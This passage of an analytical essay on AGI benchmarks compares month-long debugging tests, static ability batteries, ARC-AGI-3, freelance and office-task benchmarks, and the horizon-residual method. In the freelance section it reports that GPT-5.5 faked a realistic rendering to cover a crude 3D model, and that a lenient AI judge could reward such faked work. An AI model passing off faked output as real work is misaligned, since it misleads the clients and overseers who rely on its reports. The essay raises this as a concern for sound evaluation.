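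Newman saw the same problem in tests based on jobs. As AI improves, employers redefine jobs around the things it can't yet do. An AI could do everything a software engineer did in 2023 and still not get hired as one, because the job has changed. A hiring test therefore needs a fixed job description, which will gradually go out of date.

### What a test should state in advance

A well-specified test of month-long debugging would publish these decisions before the first run:

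- **Tasks:** the type of fault, the records it comes from, the rule for choosing among them, and the experience of the people who supply the human times. The tasks themselves stay private.
- **Conditions:** the harness, tools, permissions and budget, the time allowed, and what human colleagues know and may reveal.
- **Attempts:** one scored attempt per task, and a public record of every model version entered, including those that fail.
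- **Completion:** whether a mitigation is enough or the agent must repair the root cause, and how long the service must then run normally.
- **Judges:** who they are, who pays them, how many review each result, and how often they accept human work when they don't know its source.
- **Invalid results:** how cheating counts, and who may declare a task broken. An examiner who looks for flaws only in the tasks an agent failed will raise its score.
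- **Pass mark:** the success rate, the confidence level and the number of failures allowed, such as no more than two in 30 tasks.

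## Comparison with static test batteries

An examiner who can't wait months for a result can instead give an AI many short tests and add up the scores. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) worked out such a battery in detail in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult.

### Ten abilities at ten points each

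The battery follows the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. They grouped tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly, and treated each group as evidence of a shared ability. The model has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow this model to some extent.

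Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities to AI and gave each one 10% of the total score. By their definition, an AI that scores 100% is an AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find a battery's warranty period in a document | 6% | 10% |
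| Mathematics | Solve a competition problem in algebra | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Fit a 14-day trip to three cities around the available flights | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Pick the nonsense words out of a short list and put them in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a phone number two days later | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, without inventing facts on other questions | 4% | 4% |
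| Visual processing | Find the shape that matches another after rotation | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy as much of a passage as possible in a minute | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

Each ability has parts with their own scoring rules. Mathematics has five areas worth 2% each, and in each area an AI earns 1% for basic skill and another 1% for proficiency. For one kind of reasoning, Hendrycks and colleagues use Raven's matrices, puzzles in which the test taker works out the rule behind a pattern. An AI earns nothing for scoring below the average person, 1% for scoring between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and 2% for scoring at or above the 90th. It takes the test twice, once with pictures and once with descriptions in words, so the puzzles are worth 4% altogether.

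Some scoring rules are all-or-nothing. An AI gets the 4% for avoiding invented facts only if it gives false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions on the SimpleQA test, without searching the web. A model that cut its rate of false answers from 30% to 6% would be much more trustworthy, but its total score wouldn't change.

This battery is less static than most because it specifies tasks, and anyone can grade an AI on them with the best tests available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues generally treat a good score on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient, and they recommend rephrasing questions to detect models that have memorized the answers. However, two graders could give the same model different total scores by choosing different tests.

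Hendrycks and colleagues also chose to weight every ability equally, at 10%. In people, on-the-spot reasoning predicts performance on other mental tests, which could justify a higher weight, but they gave it the same weight because the correlation may not hold for AI. They acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable.

The weights affect how well the total predicts success at debugging. Planning and adaptation are worth only 1% each. Adaptation tests whether an AI can infer a hidden rule from feedback and abandon it when the rule changes, which is much like giving up a wrong guess about a bug. GPT-5 scored zero on it. An AI could score zero on both and still get a total of 98%. Musical judgment and rhythm are also worth 1% each, although neither would help an AI diagnose an overloaded server.

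In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so GPT-5's score of 57% describes a model from August 2025, not the current state of AI. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) expected further gains. Khoja, who helped design the battery, estimated a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

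### A high total with no memory

Hendrycks and colleagues say that an AI with full marks in nine abilities and none in long-term memory storage would score 90%, but would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They therefore recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes changing the total instead. An ordinary average lets a strength make up for a weakness. A generalized mean can limit this:

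M_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s_n^p)/n)^(1/p)

Here s is the score for each ability, n is the number of abilities, and p controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the nth root. When p is −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's from 58% (one point above the published total) to 24%.

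If GPT-5's memory storage score rose from 0 to 30% of full marks and its other scores stayed the same, its ordinary average would rise only from 57% to 60%, while its geometric mean would rise from about 15% to 54%. A developer could raise the ordinary average by working on any ability, but would have to work on memory to raise the geometric mean.

The stricter total also has a problem, because it depends on the number used to replace zeros. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number. GPT-5's 15% assumes that this number is one millionth of full marks. If it were 1% of full marks, the same answers would score 39%.

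Fourati argues that the lower scores are more realistic because they resemble results on hard reasoning tests. GPT-5's 24% is near the 18% that its Pro version scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and GPT-4's 7% is near the 6% it scored on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak support because there are only two comparisons, each with a different test, and percentages on unrelated scales can match by coincidence.

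The deeper disagreement is about whether an agent needs the missing ability. The battery tests memory in a new session with external tools disabled. In one test, the AI learns a procedure for cleaning a certain type of data and has to apply it after a week of other experiences. An agent that saved the procedure to a file and reread it a week later would get no credit, although many employers would be satisfied with that.

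Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that putting everything into a long context window is expensive and fails on work that requires days or weeks of accumulated context. Later evidence is mixed. Agents in MirrorCode completed weeks' worth of work using summaries instead of lasting memory, but they could check their progress against the original program. Agents searching for an unexplained fault would have no such check, so that task would test the claim more fairly.

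A sustained-work test can be scored without deciding whether notes count as memory. If the agent finds the fault, its notes were good enough for that job. Similarly, the battery disables web search to measure what a model knows, but an engineer who gets an unfamiliar error message should search for it.

### A mixed list and a set of puzzles

The forecasting site Metaculus has a question about when the first general AI system will arrive. To qualify, a single system must do all four of the following: pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it, assemble a complicated model car from its instructions, score well on exam questions in many subjects, and solve programming problems of the kind that employers use in job interviews. The scores aren't averaged, so high exam scores can't compensate for an inability to build the car.

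Such lists are easy to understand but can age badly. In an Epoch AI podcast, Greg Burnham, who leads its benchmarking team, recalls an earlier list of achievements that were supposed to show AGI had arrived. One was a good score on Winograd schemas, sentences in which working out what a pronoun refers to takes knowledge of the world. AI mastered them, and the world didn't change overnight. Burnham still thinks the result was a meaningful sign that people would soon be able to talk to computers. His colleague Tom Adamczewski replies that if AI had stopped improving at that point, it would have had little impact.

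ARC-AGI instead tests one ability, learning something unfamiliar from very little experience. In the early versions, the test taker sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with interactive environments. The player has to discover the rules of each environment, and people can solve all of them.

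When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best AI model scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September with the foundation's standard harness. A different harness, which uses features OpenAI designed for managing context, raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 37.2 points to 99.9%. The foundation doesn't claim that GPT-6 Astra is an AGI.

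Even a test meant to measure one ability can depend on others. Khoja and Hiscott describe an engineer who enlarged some ARC-AGI puzzles without changing their logic. Models did much worse on the larger puzzles, though a person would hardly notice the difference. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that models may fail such puzzles because they have trouble seeing them, not because they can't reason. The large effect of context management on ARC-AGI-3 similarly suggests that some of what looked like an inability to learn may have been an inability to keep track of what had already happened. Losing track in this way is also a common cause of failure in long software projects.

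### Passing the bar exam and practising law

The main objection to static test batteries is that they measure proxies. A bar exam, for example, doesn't test whether a lawyer can find out what a client left out, remember a case for months or notice when the other side changes its strategy. People who pass the exam usually have enough of these abilities or can acquire them, but an AI may pass without any of them.

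Hendrycks and colleagues partly accept this argument, since they doubt that the correlations between human abilities apply to AI. They respond by testing more abilities separately. But a lawyer has to use these abilities together and notice which one the situation requires. A model might recall a story after two days when an examiner asks about it, yet fail to connect a server log with something it read two days earlier.

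They also point out that their definition concerns human-level cognition and doesn't directly predict automation. They use a separate term, Replacement AI, for systems that do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people. The proxy objection is therefore stronger against someone who treats a 95% score as evidence that an AI can replace an engineer than against someone who uses the score only to describe the AI's mental abilities.

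Experience with other tests partly supports the objection. GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions that people can't easily answer with a web search. In the Epoch AI podcast, Adamczewski says that in 2020 he would have expected an AI that got half of them right to affect the economy much more than such models did. He suspects that the complexity of long, real tasks may be inherently difficult to fit into a benchmark.

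Burnham thinks people expected too much of benchmark scores. In his view, a high score on GPQA does show that a model can answer self-contained science questions. He makes the same point about GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks. Each task comes with the documents the worker needs, and the result is usually another document. Success means that people can hand tasks like these to AI, as programmers do with small bug fixes, but it doesn't mean that AI can do anyone's whole job.

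A month-long test also relies on proxies. For example, success at rebuilding programs from exact descriptions is weak evidence that a system can find the cause of the search-index overload. Making a test longer brings it closer to real work only if the examiner also includes the uncertainty, colleagues and delays of that work.

### Finding out what is missing

A good reply to the proxy argument is that a battery can show developers what to fix. Khoja and Hiscott examined GPT-5's weaknesses one by one. On a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-5 scored 70.8%, compared with 43.8% for GPT-4o a year earlier and 88.9% for the average person. On a test of spatial navigation, GPT-5 scored 59.7% and GPT-4o scored 38.8%. Both abilities were improving quickly, so Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close the gap.

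By contrast, they thought long-term memory storage, on which both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero, would take a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models in 2024. Whether or not they are right, a developer can use this analysis to decide what to work on first.

A developer learns much less from a failed month-long project. Suppose an agent spends four weeks on the search-index fault without finding the cause. It may never have thought to record each file's share of the load. It may have recorded it but lost the result when the harness condensed its notes, or it may have misunderstood what the Bigtable team told it. The agent fails the test in all three cases, but the first calls for better reasoning, the second for better memory and the third for better communication.

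The agent's log would help diagnose a failure, and several benchmarks for long tasks sort failures by type. But the log shows what happened before the failure, which isn't always what caused it, as with the agents that kept repeating the same command.

### What length adds to a task

*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to determine how much a long task measures that short ones don't, which would help in choosing between short and long tests. Its premise is that an agent can fail at a long task for reasons that have little to do with the task's length.

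If a job consists of four repairs, and an agent succeeds at each 80% of the time when they are tested separately, it will complete the whole job 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the time, assuming the results are independent. If it completed the job only 10% of the time, something other than its failure rate on single repairs would have to explain the difference.

Peng and colleagues distinguish three reasons for failure on long tasks. More steps give an agent more chances to make a mistake. The steps may also be harder than those in short tasks. Finally, the agent's earlier work may make its later work harder, for example by leaving errors in the code or filling its context window with useless output. Only this last problem would disappear if the agent could start each step afresh.

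To separate them, an examiner would:

1. Divide the job into stages, each with a test that shows whether the agent has completed it.
2. Prepare a starting point for each stage, with all the earlier stages correctly done.
3. Run the agent on each stage separately, with the same model, tools and harness as in the full job.
4. Multiply the success rates to predict how often it should complete the whole job.
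5. Run the agent on the whole job and compare the results.

They call the difference the horizon residual and define it as a logarithm:

Γ = ln(expected success rate / observed success rate)

In the example, Γ is ln(0.41/0.10), or 1.41, so the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as its performance on the separate repairs would suggest. A residual near zero means the short tests predicted the long result. A negative residual means the agent did better on the whole job than expected, perhaps because it could correct earlier mistakes.

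The residual can also be divided among the stages. Peng and colleagues give an example in which the four repairs contribute 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, which corresponds to the following success rates:

| Repair | Success from a clean starting point | Success in the full job, if earlier repairs succeeded | Contribution to the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 65% | 0.2 |
| Second | 80% | 49% | 0.5 |
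| Third | 80% | 44% | 0.6 |
| Fourth | 80% | 72% | 0.1 |
| All four | 41% | 10% | 1.4 |

The agent loses the most on the third repair, so a developer would look there first, but the cause could lie earlier. A careless change during the first repair might do no harm until the third one depends on it. To test an explanation, the examiner has to change one thing, such as clearing the agent's context between repairs while keeping its code, and measure again.

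Peng and colleagues don't calculate a residual for any real benchmark, but they cite results that suggest some residuals would be large. ChainSWE gives agents series of bugs from the same project, with 304 bugs in 100 series. Agents fixed 58.9% of them when earlier bugs already had correct fixes, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. In one setting, agents failed to fix later bugs 663 times, and in 318 of those cases the same system could fix the bug from a correct starting point. At least in this benchmark, almost half of those failures involved bugs within the agents' ability.

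A second benchmark, SWE-Milestone, has 98 stages of development from seven projects. Agents score about 80% or more when they start each stage from a correct version, while the best score for continuous work is 38%. On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one agent's score fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. These figures don't give a residual, because nobody has combined the scores for separate stages into a prediction for the continuous work. Some of the drop may come from having more chances to fail.

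In a more controlled experiment, researchers varied the number of errors in a model's history while keeping the history's length and format the same. The model was less accurate when its history contained more errors. This is evidence that earlier mistakes themselves reduce later accuracy, although the task was artificial.

### The price of a residual

Calculating a residual for a month-long job would require many runs. In the four-repair example, suppose the examiner runs each repair 20 times and the whole job 20 times. The agent would complete about two of the 20 whole-job runs. Using an approximate formula from Peng and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval for the residual would be 0.02 to 2.8, so the expected success rate could be anywhere from roughly equal to the observed rate to 16 times as high. With 100 runs of the whole job, the range would narrow to between 2 and 8.5 times the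 observed rate.

Peng and colleagues warn that even this formula probably understates the uncertainty, because the runs share the same tasks. Faulty grading adds more uncertainty. They cite an audit that disagreed with 1.4% of the results from tests written for a benchmark, but with 32.4% of the results from tests taken from the original projects. Errors on that scale could hide a small residual.

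The result also depends on how the examiner divides the job. If one reasonable division produced a positive residual and another a negative one, Peng and colleagues would draw no conclusion. They accept that their proposal would be much weaker if this happened often. It would also be weaker if suitable starting points cost too much to prepare, or if the residual added nothing to what a simple comparison like ChainSWE's already shows.

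Debugging is especially hard to divide into stages. For the search-index fault, a stage might begin after the engineers had added code to record the load from each file. But an agent that started there would skip the hardest part of the problem, which was working out what to measure. It would do well on the later stages, so its failure to complete the whole job would seem to be caused by the job's length, when the agent had actually failed to choose the right measurement. Dividing the work into stages works better for a planned database change, because the steps are known in advance.

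If residuals were close to zero for some kind of work, examiners could test its parts separately and multiply the results, which would be much cheaper than running month-long projects. ChainSWE's figures suggest that they can't yet do this for repairs that build on one another.

### Whether an AGI benchmark can exist

In the Epoch AI podcast, the host asks whether there could be a benchmark so complete that a model trained to master it would certainly be an AGI. Adamczewski doesn't find the question very useful. AI is much better at some things than others, and it could transform the economy before it can do everything people can. He would prefer to choose the abilities that matter most and build a test for each.

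Burnham thinks that combining enough benchmarks into one enormous test would be possible but very expensive. He is more interested in generalization, meaning that success at one task is strong evidence of success at another. People generalize this way to some degree, which is why the bar exam works for them. He suggests keeping two unrelated tests secret, such as one of dull office work and one of video games, and watching whether new models improve at both together.

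This would be better evidence of generality than a high score on either test, but Burnham warns that a developer might happen to buy training material that resembles one of the secret tests, and nobody outside the company would know. Adamczewski adds that generalization may itself consist of many separate abilities. A model that quickly learned a new video game might have learned only how to learn video games, and could still do poorly as an office temp.

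They also explain why a battery can lose its value even if nobody cheats. Once a test becomes famous, developers work on the abilities it measures. Burnham thinks this happened to some extent with ARC-AGI. The score then shows that developers can teach a model those abilities, which is useful to know but is little evidence of how the model would do on abilities they haven't worked on. A famous set of month-long projects would have the same problem, and new projects would take longer to write than new test questions.

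### The two kinds of test side by side

| | Static test battery | Month-long software project |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Separate abilities, mostly on short tasks | Whether the agent completes one large job |
| Breadth | Wide, including sound and images in *A Definition of AGI* | Narrow, unless the examiner adds projects from other fields |
| Cost | Low for each new model, though good questions can be expensive to write | High, especially if people have to do every project first |
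| Repeatability | Easy to repeat, but the harness and the grader's choices can change the score | Slow to repeat, and live services and colleagues may behave differently each time |
| Contamination | Likely once the questions are public, though examiners can rephrase them | Avoidable with private faults, but expensive to replace any that leak |
| Diagnostic value | Shows which abilities are weak, but not how much they matter on the job | Shows that something went wrong, and often needs further experiments to show what |
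| Link to real work | Indirect | Close for similar projects, uncertain for others |

A static battery is more useful to a developer who wants to compare ten models quickly or decide what to work on next, while a long project is more useful to a company that wants to know whether it can leave an agent alone with a broken service. For a claim of AGI, the two complement each other because the battery tests many abilities briefly and the project tests a few of them for a long time.

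### Using both

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) requires an AI to pass a static test battery and then show stable performance in use. The battery is based on *A Definition of AGI* and sets minimum scores, with particular attention to memory, accurate recall and reasoning. Chojecki then scores ten features of performance in use, including planning, coordination with others and the amount of work done for the money, and combines them with a geometric mean, so a zero in any feature that counts makes the total zero.

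Two of the later requirements resemble sustained work. In one, the system must keep at least 80% of its original score for seven days while the examiner changes the web pages and software libraries around it, with no human repairs. In the other, it must discover a new tool and use it to improve its results. The examiner then takes the tool away to check that it caused the improvement, which should disappear. An examiner could likewise remove a bug fix to see whether the failure returns.

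The scale is only a proposal, and Chojecki illustrates it with synthetic experiments. Its thresholds are defaults that examiners may tighten. A system could also pass the seven-day stability requirement by handling many small changes as they came, which is a different achievement from working on one problem for a month.

Requiring models to pass a static battery first would save money. Suppose 20 models entered a test with 30 month-long tasks. Running every model on every task would take 600 attempts. If the battery eliminated 15 models first, the test would take 150.

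The saving is worthwhile only if the battery eliminates the right models. A minimum score for long-term memory would have excluded GPT-5 immediately, but it might also exclude an agent that keeps excellent notes and would have found the fault. Someone hiring an agent to debug software should leave out this minimum or let agents use their normal tools in the memory tests. The minimum makes more sense for a claim of AGI, since a system that can't retain anything without notes lacks an ability that almost every adult has.

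An examiner could also reverse the order by starting with a few long projects. If an agent failed one, the examiner would rerun parts of it from correct starting points, as Peng and colleagues suggest, and use short tests to check the abilities that seemed to be missing. An agent that lost track of its earlier guesses would get memory tests, and one that misunderstood a colleague would get tests of whether it can infer what other people know and believe. This would cost more than a battery alone, but the examiner would know from the start that the weakness had affected real work.

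## Whether success in software work shows general ability

An AI that passed a test of month-long debugging would be good at month-long debugging, but calling it an AGI requires inferring that it could also do very different work. Concluding that an AI is not general because it failed the test is a separate inference, and either inference can be wrong even if the other is right.

How much a result should change anyone's mind depends on how often general and narrow systems would pass. Bayes' rule gives the chance that a system is general after it passes:

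P(general | pass) = g × a / (g × a + (1 − g) × b)

Here g is the chance before the test that the system is general, a is the chance that a general system passes, and b is the chance that a narrow one does. After a failure, 1 − a and 1 − b replace a and b. The table uses invented figures and a g of 20%.

| General systems that pass | Narrow systems that pass | Chance of being general after a pass | Chance after a failure |
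|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 80% | 5% |
| 80% | 40% | 33% | 8% |
| 10% | 5% | 33% | 19% |

If narrow systems often pass, a pass means little. If general systems rarely pass, a failure hardly changes the original 20%.

### The "AGI-complete" conjecture

Steve Newman's suggestion that complex debugging is "AGI-complete" implies that narrow systems would almost never pass such a test. Writing as snewman, he said he wouldn't be surprised if debugging took such a varied mix of exploration, logical reasoning and code analysis that "you pretty much have to be a general AGI" to do it well. This is looser than the computer science usage that the term echoes, where a problem is complete for a class if a method for solving it can be adapted to every other problem in the class.

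The conjecture depends on three premises:

- Complex debugging requires many different abilities.
- An AI can't acquire those abilities for software alone.
- The mix includes most of what people mean by general intelligence.

The search-index fault supports the first premise, because finding it required the AI to guess, measure, remember and ask another team questions. The third premise is weaker, because an AI that could not see or hear might have found the same fault.

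The second premise is the most disputed. Newman's argument about training data supports it, because an AI with few examples of long debugging to imitate would have to rely on more general abilities. He also suspected that high-level work in most other fields was close to AGI-complete. If so, an AI that mastered such work in one field should soon master it in the others, which researchers can check.

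### Why software skill may run ahead

Developers can train a model on tasks by rewarding the attempts that succeed, a method called reinforcement learning. It works best with many tasks and an easy way to score them, and software offers both. Daxerer and colleagues created hundreds of faults by altering working programs, and a developer could do the same on a larger scale and use automatic tests to score each repair.

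A developer could score a million attempts with ten-second test runs in under three hours on 1,000 machines. Having three people each spend 20 minutes reviewing every attempt would take a million hours, or about 500 years of full-time work for one person.

Open-source projects also publish their past bug fixes, often with the bug reports that prompted them. These records usually show the fix but not the search that led to it, so Newman was right that examples of long debugging were scarce. But a model can learn from its own debugging attempts when automated tests check the results.

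A narrow system could therefore become good at fixing faults that come with clear tests. This is less likely for faults like the one in the search index, where the team waited a week or two to check each guess. Fixing faults with such slow feedback would be better evidence of general ability.

### Time horizons in other fields

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared nine existing benchmarks. Where only a total score was available, METR assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as on its own tasks, then calculated the time horizon that would produce that score.

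OSWorld, in which an agent operates a computer through its screen, provides an example. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* gives a median human time of about 112 seconds and a score of a little over 40% for the best systems of that period. If every task took 112 seconds, METR's assumption would give:

0.4/0.6 = (h/112)^0.87

The time horizon h is then about 70 seconds. For software, mathematics and science questions, METR found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more.

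Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but they were growing about as fast. METR put computer use about two years behind. At one doubling every four months, two years is six doublings, or a factor of 64. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months. At that rate, a horizon would grow eightfold in five years, compared with more than 30,000-fold if it doubled every four months.

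Part of the gap in computer use may have had little to do with intelligence. OSWorld's developers attributed 75% of failed examples to inaccurate mouse clicks. But agents also did badly on WebArena, where they could read a web page's underlying structure, so clicking probably doesn't explain the whole gap. METR warns that its estimates for individual benchmarks are noisy, and that none of the benchmarks covers the main skills of managers or nurses.

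Computer use has improved since then. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* gives OpenAI's scores on OSWorld 2.0, a newer test of computer use. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step workflows. The 40 minutes are how long the AI ran, not how long a person would need, so the OSWorld 2.0 score doesn't show whether computer use is still two years behind software.

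### Freelance projects and office tasks

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test based on paid freelance work. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork. The projects took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours. Reviewers compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The test excludes physical labor, direct contact with clients and work that needs long-term evaluation.

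One client wants an engagement ring redesigned with a marquise-cut stone instead of an emerald-cut one. The freelancer must deliver a 3D model and realistic pictures of the ring in rose and yellow gold. None of the three AI models in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* produced an acceptable ring, although Claude Fable 5 came closest.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. In October 2026, Scale Labs listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% and GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%, a difference of about one project. The same page listed Claude Opus 5 at 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a set of software tasks from public open-source projects.

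Office work looks more favorable. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of professional tasks based on the work of experienced professionals in 44 occupations. In updated results, the best model matched or beat human experts in about 74% of comparisons. GPT-6 Astra also needs fewer steps than other models. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it used 24 turns per GDPval task, compared with 60 for Claude Opus 5.

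The difference between 74% and 21% probably reflects the kind of work. GDPval tasks usually produce a document, while many freelance projects require video, audio or 3D models. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on both benchmarks to go along with practical usefulness. But they consider the tasks too self-contained for a high score to show that AI could automate a whole profession.

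Freelance projects also show how much harder it is to check work without automatic tests. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and calibrated it on older models. For GPT-5.5, the judge put the success rate at 17.9%, while human reviewers put it at 6.3%. In a bathroom design project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a realistic picture, while its actual 3D model was crude. A judge had to open the 3D model in the right program to notice this. A developer who used such a judge to train an agent could reward faked work.

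### What the gaps do to the conjecture

The gaps count against the second premise. If skill at software came mainly from general ability, models that solve almost every task in a software benchmark should succeed on more than a fifth of freelance projects.

Part of this gap comes from stricter judging. METR's merge study found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Applying that figure to SWE-Bench Pro V2 would reduce the 99.4% score to about 50%, which is still more than twice the best freelance score. The Center for AI Safety found that AI did no worse on freelance projects that took people longer, so project length doesn't explain the rest of the gap.

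The conjecture could still be true of the hardest faults. No agent has yet shown that it can reliably trace faults that would take a person a month to trace, and SWE-Bench Pro V2 contains much easier work. But defending the conjecture this way means accepting that most success at software, including most debugging, is weak evidence of general intelligence.

Even then, the third premise would remain a problem. According to the Center for AI Safety, a skilled professional can transcribe music quickly, but current AI still can't do it, so an agent could find every fault in a search index and still be unable to transcribe a tune.

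### A long book and a new lidar

Passing the test may also be weak evidence of ability in other software work of the same length. Steven Byrnes raised a similar objection to Richard Ngo's t-AGI. He gave two examples of month-long tasks and expected AI to be able to summarize a very long book well before it could work on a new kind of lidar.

To Byrnes, the important part of his weeks on the lidar was what he learned. Afterwards, if someone suggested a laser with lower peak power, he could immediately list the effects on the lidar's performance and some possible remedies, even if the question had never come up. He also imagined a person who spends weeks taking apart a machine unlike anything on the internet and can then suggest improvements after a second's thought. Byrnes doubted that a language model could gain this kind of understanding just from the text in its context window.

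Ngo replied in the comments on *Clarifying and predicting AGI* that a month of original lidar research is a one-month task, so it already requires a one-month AGI. He thought it unfair to test an AI against an expert using questions about the one device the expert had been studying, because GPT-4 would have information about lidar in general that the expert didn't. He still expected AI to master different one-month tasks closer together in time than people would otherwise think.

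The freelance results partly support Byrnes. Across many kinds of work, the time a person needs for a task did not predict whether AI would succeed at it. METR found that it does predict success within software, which supports Ngo. But neither study compared familiar and unfamiliar problems of the same length, which was Byrnes's main concern.

An examiner could make that comparison with two month-long faults, one in a well-documented open-source program and one in a private system with an unusual design. After each repair, the examiner could ask the agent about changes nobody had discussed. For the search index, the examiner might ask how much indexing the busiest files once an hour would reduce the servers' load. An agent that understood the system should be able to estimate this without starting a new investigation.

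### Most people would fail too

Most people couldn't trace a month-long software fault, yet nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. The July 2025 forum post *If your AGI definition excludes most humans, it sucks* makes this objection, which implies that the test measures expertise.

Newman won silver at the International Mathematical Olympiad twice in high school, and by then he had been programming for almost ten years. But he had no idea how to plan a project or approach a debugging session. Almost two and a half years after his first medal, he struggled to debug a fairly simple exercise for a college class. He told this story to show that an AI with an olympiad medal might be a poor engineer. It also shows that a person with plenty of general ability can be bad at debugging.

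One reply is that AI should be compared with experts anyway. Ngo argues that it makes little sense to talk about beating "most humans" at coding or chess, because most people have little experience of either. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, adds that employers don't hire randomly selected people. This is a good reason to use experts when testing whether an AI can do a job, but it doesn't turn a failed test into evidence that the AI isn't general.

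A stronger reply is that many people who would fail the test today could learn to pass it. A commenter on *AGI is Here* proposes defining AGI as AI that can do most jobs that are fully remote, require only written communication, and can be taught to an average person. But an AI could meet this definition because its developers had trained it for each of those jobs. A commenter on Ngo's post argues that an AI that could do every existing profession but couldn't learn new ones would still fall short of people.

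A fairer test would let the agent learn on the job. Suppose an examiner takes 40 faults from a private system that the agent has never seen and randomly assigns 20 to practice and 20 to the test. One copy of the agent works through the practice faults with feedback, then takes the test with its notes. Another copy takes the test without practice. If the first copy repairs 12 of the 20 test faults and the second repairs 6, practice has doubled the success rate from 30% to 60%.

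If an agent still failed after plenty of practice and did no better than the fresh copy, that would show a weakness in learning, which is stronger evidence against generality than one failed test. Passing without practice would show expertise, but not whether the agent could learn a different job.

People disagree about how well current agents learn as they work. One commenter on *AGI is Here* calls continual learning a major gap, because retrieving stored text and summarizing old context have limits. Another thinks agents may already have a weak but sufficient form of continual learning when they update their own notes and skills and work in groups.

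### The dispute over whether AGI has arrived

*AGI is Here* appeared in February 2026, about two weeks after the release of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3. It proposes that an AGI must be able to think, make plans, and achieve goals, and must be flexible enough to attempt most tasks that people can do. It argues that the new models' success on the first three criteria is hard to deny and calls them "minimum viable AGI", but acknowledges that they can't make a peanut butter sandwich. It attributes this limitation more to their harnesses than to the models.

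Critics in the comments objected that Newman's main evidence is coding. One wrote that the models are much less competent in other areas. Another had expected earlier models to cope elsewhere because they planned and checked their own work so well in coding, but they became confused in even slightly unfamiliar situations. He concluded that the models had learned to direct their own thinking mainly within a narrow field. This is what one would expect if Newman's second premise is false.

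The author later said that he wrote the essay mostly out of alarm, and that he wasn't trying to give a rigorous definition. His fourth criterion is also weak, since an AI can attempt a task without being good at it.

Todd compared the models of early 2026 with four prominent definitions and concluded that they met none of them:

- Google DeepMind's researchers require the performance of a median skilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks.
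- *A Definition of AGI* requires human-level scores on ten abilities.
- The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton requires AI to be at least as good as people at nearly all cognitive tasks.
- OpenAI requires AI to outperform people at most economically valuable work.

Todd thought AI was still worse than almost everyone at managing anything that took more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom. He also thought it struggled to navigate simple websites, deal with people trying to cheat it, and learn from experience over long periods. Part of this list soon became outdated, since press accounts of METR's new suite put the best models' time horizon at about a work week. But METR's tasks are mostly software, and dealing with an unreliable contractor is a different kind of problem.

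Todd also rejects the argument that current models are intelligent enough and need only better harnesses. He thinks the models themselves lack some of the necessary skills. He adds that if AGI requires a harness that nobody has built, AGI doesn't exist yet.

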